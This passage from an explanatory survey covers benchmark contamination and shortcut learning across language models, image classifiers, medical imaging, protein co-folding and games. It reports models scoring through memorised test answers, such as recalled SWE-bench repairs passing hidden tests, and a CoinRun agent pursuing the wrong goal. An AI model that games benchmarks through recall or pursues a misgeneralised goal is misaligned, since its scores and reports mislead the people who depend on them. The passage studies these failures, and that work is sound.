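The problems in the two AIME rows come from the same competition and have the same style, but Qwen2.5 was released between the two sets and could complete only the older problems. With the last 40 percent of each problem missing, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems and 2 percent of the LiveMathBench problems.

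The finding cast doubt on some surprising claims about reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 2025, other researchers reported that Qwen models improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama models gained little or nothing.

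Wu and colleagues got the same result on MATH-500 with a coin flip as the reward. Much of the gain came from the prompt format. The base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored low at first because the prompts used a chat layout that was not in its training data, and it did much better without that layout, before any reinforcement learning. But random rewards still raised its accuracy somewhat above this fairer baseline.

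The remaining gain could come from stored answers or from Qwen's strength in mathematics. To find out which, Wu and colleagues had a program generate new arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these at a time and tested it on another 300. Its results improved steadily with correct rewards and collapsed when the rewards were reversed. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded when the expressions grew from five steps to ten. They conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

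They also explain how random rewards can have an effect. The training algorithm restrains changes of more than 20 percent in a token's probability. If random rewards push a probability past either limit, later updates tend to push it back. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, they are 0.68 and 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so the downward correction never happens. On average, random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already considers very likely, including memorised answers.

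The same mechanism should also strengthen a correct method that the model knows well, even without contamination. The new expressions also differ from MATH-500 in that their answers are often long decimals, and the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses. Random rewards on new competition problems would be a closer comparison. Even so, the gain on MATH-500 is no longer good evidence that a model can learn mathematics from random rewards.

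### Remembering software repairs

Contamination is a particular problem for programming tests, because they often use public code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a report of a real bug whose original repair is also public, and hidden tests check the model's own repair.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a bug report and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On popular projects outside the benchmark, the best results were only a little over 50 percent. Some reports mention the file or a related import, so the researchers also calculated scores for only the reports that don't. On those, o3 got 70 percent right in the benchmark, 50 percent on mostly newer bugs from the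 same projects, and 47 percent on other projects.

Most of that gap is between older and newer bugs in the same projects, so o3 probably remembered particular tasks, not just the projects in general. Alternatively, files may have moved since o3's training, and it gave their old locations. The test also doesn't show how much recall matters in practice, because a model normally has the code and can search for the right file.

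OpenAI found a case in which recall did help. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of the hidden tests require details missing from the bug report. One task can only be passed with a new parameter called edit_only. GPT-5.2 solved it, and in its written reasoning it mentioned that the parameter was probably added around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash recited one repair when given only the task's number. This questioning shows what a model has stored, but not how often the model uses it. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

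Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated the effect on scores by disguising the projects. They renamed files and functions ("QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reworded the bug reports, reordered the code, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it does. Accuracy fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. In the three models for which they tried each change separately, renaming lowered accuracy the most, while rewording the reports had almost no effect.

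Strange names could make code harder to understand even for a programmer who has never seen it. Chen and colleagues therefore disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.3 percent) with or without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had cut its success rate by about a quarter, from 46.8 to 35.6 percent. A similar drop on the new tasks would be only four or five tasks, so chance could have hidden it. The number of steps the model took is stronger evidence, because the disguise increased it by 76 percent on the old tasks but only 8 percent on the new ones.

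### Sentence pairs without nouns

A high score on damaged questions can look like memorisation. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Models still do well on MNLI, a popular test of this task, after researchers delete all the nouns, even though people find many of the damaged items difficult or impossible. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested two explanations for these scores in November 2026.

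If the models have memorised the test, they should do better on items whose text was in their training data, and best on the tests most likely to have leaked. If they use shortcuts, they should do better on items whose hypothesis alone gives away the answer, whether or not those items were in the training data. This advantage should disappear when the researchers delete the cue words.

Removing the nouns from the premise "The committee approved the plan" and the hypothesis "The committee never approved the plan" leaves "The approved the" and "The never approved the". The hypothesis still contains "never", which is a cue because negation often goes with contradiction in MNLI. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes that cue, since both sentences become "committee approved plan".

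To compare models with different starting scores, the researchers calculate how much of its performance above chance a model retains:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the accuracy on the intact items, s_pert is the accuracy on the damaged ones, and c is the accuracy from guessing, which is one third when there are three possible answers. A model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent has an R of about 65. An R of 100 means no loss of accuracy, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing.

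Damaged text also makes some models give the same answer almost every time. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 percent of the MNLI items. Where a model's answer scores were available, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. This correction raised DeepSeek's R from 22 to 49.

The systems that answered without first reasoning retained 36 to 72 percent on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses meant to fool strong models. Size made little difference. On MNLI, the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 retained 68 percent and the 32-billion-weight version retained 70 percent. Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model, retained about as much on ANLI (38 percent) as on MNLI (43 percent).

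MNLI is old and widely copied, so memorisation could still explain this result. But models did no better on items whose premise was in OLMo's training data. Of 80 comparisons, seven showed a significant difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. This only tests familiarity with the premise, because too few of the hypotheses were in the data to compare.

To test the shortcut explanation, the researchers trained a simple program to guess the answer from the words of the hypothesis alone. It got 54.3 percent of the MNLI items right. Three of the open-weight models lost less accuracy on these items than on the others when the nouns were missing, and more when only nouns and verbs remained. The commercial models didn't show this pattern on MNLI, and GPT-4o showed the opposite when the nouns were missing.

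The most direct test used 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two language models from outside the study wrote most of the hypotheses. They imitated MNLI for 168 items and had to avoid its best-known cues for 148. The other 52 items each paired an earlier and a later version of the same Wikipedia sentence. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed.

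No model could have memorised these items. If memorisation explained the results on MNLI, the models should therefore lose their robustness on both kinds. If shortcuts explained them, the models should still cope well with the items in MNLI's style. The table shows R for six of the eight models:

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cues avoided | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cues avoided |
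|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

When nouns were removed, all eight models retained more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained less on those items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that shortcuts, not memorisation, explain why models cope so well with damaged MNLI items.

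The reversal is the best evidence for this, because items that were simply easier should have kept their advantage under both kinds of damage. Still, the two sets differ in more than their cues; the hypotheses without cues are longer, for example. Most items also had only one volunteer to check them, and all eight models answered the same few hundred items. The researchers accept that memorisation may still play a part in the commercial models' results on MNLI itself.

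This conclusion applies to damaged questions. On the intact new items without the usual cues, the models scored 93 to 98 percent, so they can draw these inferences without relying on the cues. A high score on the intact MNLI doesn't show whether they drew the inferences or relied on the cues.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Somebody may already have written something similar to most new questions. Open problems in mathematics are the strongest examples of unseen questions, because there is no existing answer to copy.

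On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof does not show what Claude can do alone.

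There are other cases like it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

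A model can't have copied a complete proof that nobody had written. For lesser-known problems, though, "open" may only mean that the person who made the list knew of no solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier. A model might also draw on unpublished work. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI denies this. Even a new proof can combine many known methods, as human proofs do.

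Solved problems are also weak evidence of how often a model fails. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and that they solved at least 372, or roughly 9 percent. The company has not said which ones they failed. Solving 9 percent of such hard problems is remarkable, but that figure does not measure the agents' reliability.

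In mathematics, a low success rate matters less because software such as Lean can check the proofs. If a model finds a correct proof in 1 percent of independent attempts, it has a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and Lean will reject the failures. Without such a check, mistakes are harder to catch. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that three of the company's 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, all from a group without Lean proofs. Someone who asks a model to count the mugs in a picture usually gets one answer and no proof. On simple questions of that kind in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model tested, was not consistently correct on about 8 percent of the question families.

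## Changed conditions outside language: images, hospitals, molecules and games

Programs that classify photographs, read X-rays, predict the shapes of molecules or play games also learn from examples. The conditions they work in often change without anyone editing a test, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or someone mounts a wildlife camera at a different angle. Many of the best-known cases of shortcut learning come from these fields.

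### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write x for an input, such as a patient's test results, and y for the right answer, such as the diagnosis. P(y | x) is the probability of y for a given x. Three kinds of shift differ in which probabilities change between training and use:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes, but P(y | x) stays the same. A model learns to predict heart attacks from the age, blood pressure and cholesterol of patients who are mostly over 60, and a clinic then uses it for people who are mostly in their forties. Two people with the same readings still have the same risk.
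- Label shift: P(y) changes, but P(x | y) stays the same. A model learns to recognise flu in winter, and doctors keep using it in summer. Flu causes the same symptoms as before, but fewer patients have it.
- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, so a reading of 135/85 went from normal to high.

Label shift can make a model's predictions much less reliable even though the disease looks the same. Suppose the flu model flags 90 percent of patients with flu and 10 percent of those without it. If 30 percent of patients have flu, 79 percent of the flagged patients really have it. If only 3 percent have flu, the figure falls to 22 percent. Label shift therefore changes P(y | x) too, but knowing the new frequency of flu is enough to correct for it.

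Failures under covariate shift are the most informative about what a system has learned. The right answer to each input stays the same, so a system that has learned the rule should still be right, while one that uses a shortcut may not be. Under concept shift, the right answers change, so even a system that learned the old rule perfectly will fail unless someone tells it about the change, for example by specifying base nine when prompting it for a sum. Real shifts often combine several types. A new hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and its own diagnostic habits.

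### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, such as "goldfish" and "throne", and was the main test for image classifiers in the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photos from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 photos and asked them to select, for example, every goldfish. At least ten workers saw each photo, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

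The grids also contained original ImageNet photos, so the researchers could measure both sets in the same way. For each category, they picked ten new photos whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. For example, if 40 percent of the original goldfish photos had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they picked four of the ten new photos from that range.

Every model did worse on the new photos, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. With 10,000 new photos, chance accounts for at most about one point of the drop.

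Developers had spent almost a decade choosing models by their scores on the same test photos, so these models might have fitted the old test without getting better at recognising objects. In that case, the newest models should have gained little on the new test. But the scores followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 60 percent on the old photos scores about 46 on the new ones, and a model that scores 80 percent scores about 69. Each additional point on the old test goes with slightly more than one additional point on the new one. Recht and colleagues note that overfitting could still have lowered every model's score by about the same amount, which would not show up in this comparison.

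They suspected that the new photos were harder, and built two more test sets from the same pool to see how much the selection mattered:

| Photos chosen for each category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that match the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Ten with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

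The original photos had an average frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements, so the matched set should have been about equally hard. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it wasn't. If you flip many fair coins ten times each and keep only those that land heads every time, their record matches that of rigged coins that always land heads. But on the next flip, the fair coins will land heads only half the time.

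Most of the candidate photos from Flickr were less clear than ImageNet's, which had already gone through a selection. A candidate that nine out of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have been lucky than an original with the same score. In a simplified model, the matched set behaves like a mixture in which

n / (n + α + β)

of the photos are as clear as the originals and the rest are like unselected candidates. Here n is the number of workers per photo, and α and β describe how the candidates' true frequencies are spread. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29 percent of the photos are like unselected candidates.

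Engstrom and colleagues collected ratings from 40 new workers for each photo. The average frequency was 85.2 percent for the original photos and 80.7 percent for the new ones. Correcting for this difference shrank the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. When the researchers repeated the matching with fewer of the original ratings, the drop grew from 12 points with ten workers to 14 with five, as their explanation predicts.

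Most of the drop therefore came from harder photos, though they may be harder only for these models. In a similar experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten categories, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new photos.

### Predicting the new score from the old one

The line between old and new scores isn't peculiar to ImageNet. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models on old and changed data, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photos from new cameras. For many shifts, the scores were close to a straight line after this conversion:

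Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where a single point is harder to gain. The constants u and v depend on the shift, not the model. For the satellite images, the line accounted for 98 percent of the variation between models.

Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple way in which such a line could arise. Suppose each photo has a difficulty and each model has a skill s, and that the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty). If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

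Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

New photos have a different μ and σ, which changes every model's score according to the same line. For example, with u = 1 and v = −0.3, a model that scored 50 percent on the original photos scores 38 percent on the new ones, one that scored 80 percent scores 71, and one that scored 95 percent scores 91. The new photos are harder by the same amount for all three models, but the best model loses four points and the weakest loses twelve. A smaller accuracy drop for a better model is therefore weak evidence that it uses fewer shortcuts.

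You can't tell how a model works from its position on the line either. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, neural networks were on the same line as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store the training photos and give a new photo the label of the most similar stored ones.

Miller and colleagues also proved that a line appears in a simplified setting, where each of two categories is a cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift rescales the clouds and pushes them in a random direction. When d is large, that direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction a given classifier uses to separate the categories, so the push hardly affects its answers. The deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. But the proof assumes that the direction of the push is independent of the classifier. Moving the cows from grass to sand changes a cue that some models use, so models with equal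 scores on the old photos may differ widely on the new ones.

The relation also broke down when the researchers added random noise to the CIFAR-10 photos. The line then accounted for only 44 percent of the variation, compared with 93 percent for noise that had the same statistical pattern as the photos. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can even reverse. Wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can cause models that do better on familiar data to do worse after a shift.

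### Equal scores and different behaviour

The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, a set of images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The task is to tell whether an image contains tumour tissue, and the test images come from a hospital not in the training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95 percent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

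D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The resulting models scored almost the same on standard tests but differed more on stress tests, such as pixelated photos or eye scans from an unfamiliar type of camera.

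The researchers also use an epidemic to illustrate the idea. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows roughly as

I(t) = I(0) × e^((b − r)t)

where b is the number of people that one infected person infects per day, and r is the share of infected people who recover per day. The early case counts reveal only the difference b − r. Both b = 0.3 with r = 0.1 and b = 0.5 with r = 0.3 give growth of about 22 percent a day. But in the standard model of an epidemic, the largest share of the population that is ill at once is

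1 − (1 + ln R) / R, where R = b/r

This gives 30 percent for the first pair of values and 9 percent for the second. More early data of the same kind would hardly help to choose between the two pairs, but an estimate of how long people stay ill would.

Underspecification is the same problem as in the table for addition modulo 5, where several predictors fitted all the training pairs. Camelyon17 shows it in trained networks on a medical task. Because the models have the same standard score, a hospital can't use that score to choose between them and has to test them on its own images.

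### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues introduced the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to study a known shortcut, which is using the background to classify the bird. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training photos, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, but only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

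A program that looked only at the background would get 95 percent of the training photos right but every photo in the two rare groups wrong.

In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), an ordinary network's accuracy is 98.1 percent when the four groups have the same shares as in the training data, 88.1 percent when all four count equally, and 70.7 percent on its worst group. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports about 60 percent for the rare groups. The network must have learned something about birds, since using the background alone would give zero on those groups.

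The network saw 1,113 waterbirds in total, and their shapes don't depend on the background. If it had learned to go by shape, having only 56 photos of the rare combination would have been much less of a problem.

The network also makes no errors on the training photos, including the 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023). It most likely uses the background for most photos and memorises many of the exceptions. The predictor in the modulo-5 example that used ordinary addition and stored two answers worked the same way. Giving the rare groups more weight in training helps, although *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) finds that some such methods do much worse when the mix of species within a rare group changes.

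### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues studied chest X-rays that contained a shortcut nobody had planted. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and also tested them on images from Indiana University. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from other hospitals than on new images from the hospitals they were trained on.

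The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Knowing the hospital system helps predict pneumonia, because 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed it, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images.

The AUC measures performance as the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Ranking the images only by hospital gave 0.861 on the two training sources, because about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai but only a fifth of the other images did.

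These figures show that the pneumonia network could have used the shortcut, but not that it did. To test this, Zech and colleagues resampled the data, changing only the difference in pneumonia rates between the two sources. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on images from the two sources. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, performance improved on images from the two sources but not on those from Indiana. That pattern is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital as a cue.

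Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, which made the shortcut even easier to learn. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks trained on such data. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on images from the same sources but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The researchers highlighted the parts of each image that most affected the output and found that the networks often relied on text markers at the edges and on the patient's position, as well as on the lungs.

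### Large pretrained vision models

Most of these networks learned from one fairly small set of images. Pretrained models first learn from much larger and more varied collections, where any single cue should be less reliable. Miller and colleagues tested this by giving CIFAR-10 photos to networks trained only on ImageNet. These networks scored more similarly on the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 tests than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, although the rebuilt test was still somewhat harder. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned photos from the web, also did slightly better on the rebuilt test than its score on the original would predict.

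The advantage disappeared when developers fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10. These networks became more accurate on both tests but returned to the ordinary line. On the wildlife camera images, fine-tuned networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may have helped with unfamiliar camera angles.

Web-scale data contains its own shortcuts. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang and colleagues sorted animal photos by background, such as polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. CLIP models of several sizes did clearly worse on the unusual backgrounds, while networks trained on ImageNet were less affected. The researchers had picked backgrounds that a CLIP model had trouble with, so the result shows that a test designed around one model's shortcuts can miss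 another's, not that ImageNet networks are more robust in general.

Newer models that answer questions about images can fail when a familiar object has an unfamiliar feature. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo and colleagues added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo and an extra leg to animals, then asked leading models to count the stripes or legs. Average accuracy was about 17 percent, and most of the wrong answers were the usual number. Removing the images' backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 points, so the familiar setting seems to have triggered many of the errors.

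Those models are more than a year old. The best models of late 2026 score highly on *Humanity's First Exam*, but it doesn't compare ordinary objects with altered ones, so the scores don't show whether these models still report what an object usually looks like.

### Drug molecules in altered proteins

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. Biologists call the attached molecule a ligand. Co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together, using the protein's sequence of amino acids (its building blocks) and a chemical description of the ligand. On one common test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions without being given the pocket's location.

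A model could reach such scores by learning how atoms attract and repel each other, or by recognising the type of protein and putting the ligand where similar proteins hold theirs. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, distinguished between these explanations by changing the protein's binding pocket. This tests sensitivity, because the edit should change the answer.

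They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three ways and gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in each pocket:

| The 11 amino acids | ATP bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
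|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61% | all in the pocket, 0.2 to 2.2 ångströms from the measured position |
| All glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | all in the pocket, in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | still in or near the pocket, entirely inside it for two models |
| Each replaced by one with very different properties | 0% | still in the pocket |

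In the simulations, the glycine version still binds ATP much of the time, so a prediction that keeps ATP there is not clearly a mistake. The other two versions are much better evidence. Some predictions for them had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. But three of the four models behaved the same way with MEK1, another protein, whose structure with its ligand was not in the training data. This looks more like a shortcut that links a general type of protein to a pocket than memory of one structure. When the researchers altered the pockets of 285 complexes (proteins with their ligands), AlphaFold 3 also kept the ligand in its old position in more than half of the cases it had originally got right. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78 percent were correct for the unchanged proteins, and 42 to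 52 percent still had the ligand in the original position after the changes, so the model did respond in many cases.

Changes to the ligand gave mixed results too. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and less able to form bonds with the protein. In the simulations, the glucose stayed bound 81 percent of the time with one group, 6 percent with two, and never with three or more. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold moved it out of the pocket gradually. Boltz-1 still placed it near the pocket with methyl groups at every position. Chai-1 moved it away after the first group. The researchers count this as the expected response, although in their own simulations glucose with one group usually stayed bound.

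Part of the problem may be the input. Co-folding models usually search for related proteins and use them to guide their predictions. Changing 11 amino acids barely alters which relatives the search finds, so the network receives much of the same information as before. The models also have to put the ligand somewhere, because they have no way to indicate that it won't bind.

#### Follow-ups from 2026

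If the models rely on familiar complexes, they should do worse on unfamiliar ones. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, using 2,600 complexes published after the training data of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a similar model, Protenix. They scored each complex by how closely its pocket and ligand position resembled those in the training data. Each of the four models was right more often on complexes with higher similarity scores.

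To check whether unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, the researchers gave a conventional physics-based program the correct shape of each protein and let it place the ligand. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so ligands in the unfamiliar complexes were not unusually hard to place when the protein's shape was known.

The researchers also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar complex in the training data to each new protein, with small adjustments. This came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the most familiar complexes when only the ligand's position counted. It isn't a practical method, because the researchers used the known answer to find the most similar complex, but it shows how far a model could get by recalling the right example. Three quarters of the ligands in the test were fairly similar to something in the training data, so an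 average score hides most of the problem with unfamiliar ones.

Boltz-2, a newer model, was trained on almost two more years of data than Boltz-1 but did no better on unfamiliar complexes. In *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)*, it was good at picking out molecules that bind to some proteins but did worse than ordinary software for another, and it tended to do better when the molecules were more similar to known compounds. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 are also poor at predicting how a single changed amino acid alters a protein's shape, especially when the real effect is large. Still, *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* finds that co-folding models generally do better than older methods, though they struggle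 with new ligand positions.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined the full range of structures Boltz-2 can produce, including very unlikely ones, and found signs of both learned physics and memorisation. One protein, p38α, has two pockets that can hold the same ligand. Boltz-2 placed the ligand in the main pocket 99.97 percent of the time when no other molecule was present. When Hasyim added a second molecule that occupies the main pocket, Boltz-2 correctly placed the ligand in the other pocket 99.99 percent of the time. But the training data contains very similar arrangements, so Boltz-2 could have recalled this response.

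Boltz-2's predictions were also strongly biased towards the shapes that appear in experimental databases. Chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, is unfolded about 45 percent of the time in experiments, but Boltz-2 gave the unfolded state a probability of 0.0025 percent. For MEK1, the model produced a second ligand position that has no experimental support and that a physical calculation didn't reproduce. Hasyim suggests that this position came from other MEK1 structures in the training data, in which a different molecule has a similar chemical group at that spot.

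### A coin that moved

CoinRun is a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

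The agent could still run, jump and avoid enemies in levels it had never seen, but it had learned the wrong goal. In training, running to the right end had earned exactly the same reward as going for the coin, so the reward did not favour the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

The share of coins the agent collects can be misleading, because it often runs into a coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.1 percent of them, while a simple baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent's small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

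For a more direct comparison, Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent would have hit an invisible coin, which it couldn't have been aiming for. The agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. So it seems to have been drawn to the coin a little, but usually not enough to stop it from running to the end.

The agent missed the coin less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the training coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level. The agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, including the 80 percent where it had never seen one. If it had only learned a wider range of places to run to, it would have kept missing the coins further left.

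## Theory: why training often settles on surface features

Training on labelled examples leaves the same kind of gap as the reward in CoinRun. It reduces the loss, which is the average error on the n training examples:

L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the function the network computes, and ℓ is the penalty for answering f(xᵢ) when the right answer is yᵢ. As in the modulo-5 example, functions that agree on every training example have the same loss, so which one the network learns depends on other things, such as which features it learns first.

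### Fitting random labels

If networks were unable to memorise large datasets, a low loss would at least show that they had found some pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by giving the CIFAR-10 training photos random labels, so that a frog might count as a truck. They then trained standard networks with unchanged settings. These are the results for a small version of Inception, an image network (accuracy in percent):

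| Training labels | Regularisation | Training photos | New photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | random cropping and weight decay | 100.0 | 89.1 |
| True | none | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Random | none | 100.0 | 9.8 |

Regularisation is any technique that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. A network trained on randomly labelled photos matched every training label but did no better than guessing on new photos. Training took only a little longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95.2 percent of about a million random labels.

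This was a problem for the usual theory, which explained good results on new data by a model's limited capacity. One measure of capacity is the Rademacher complexity:

R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

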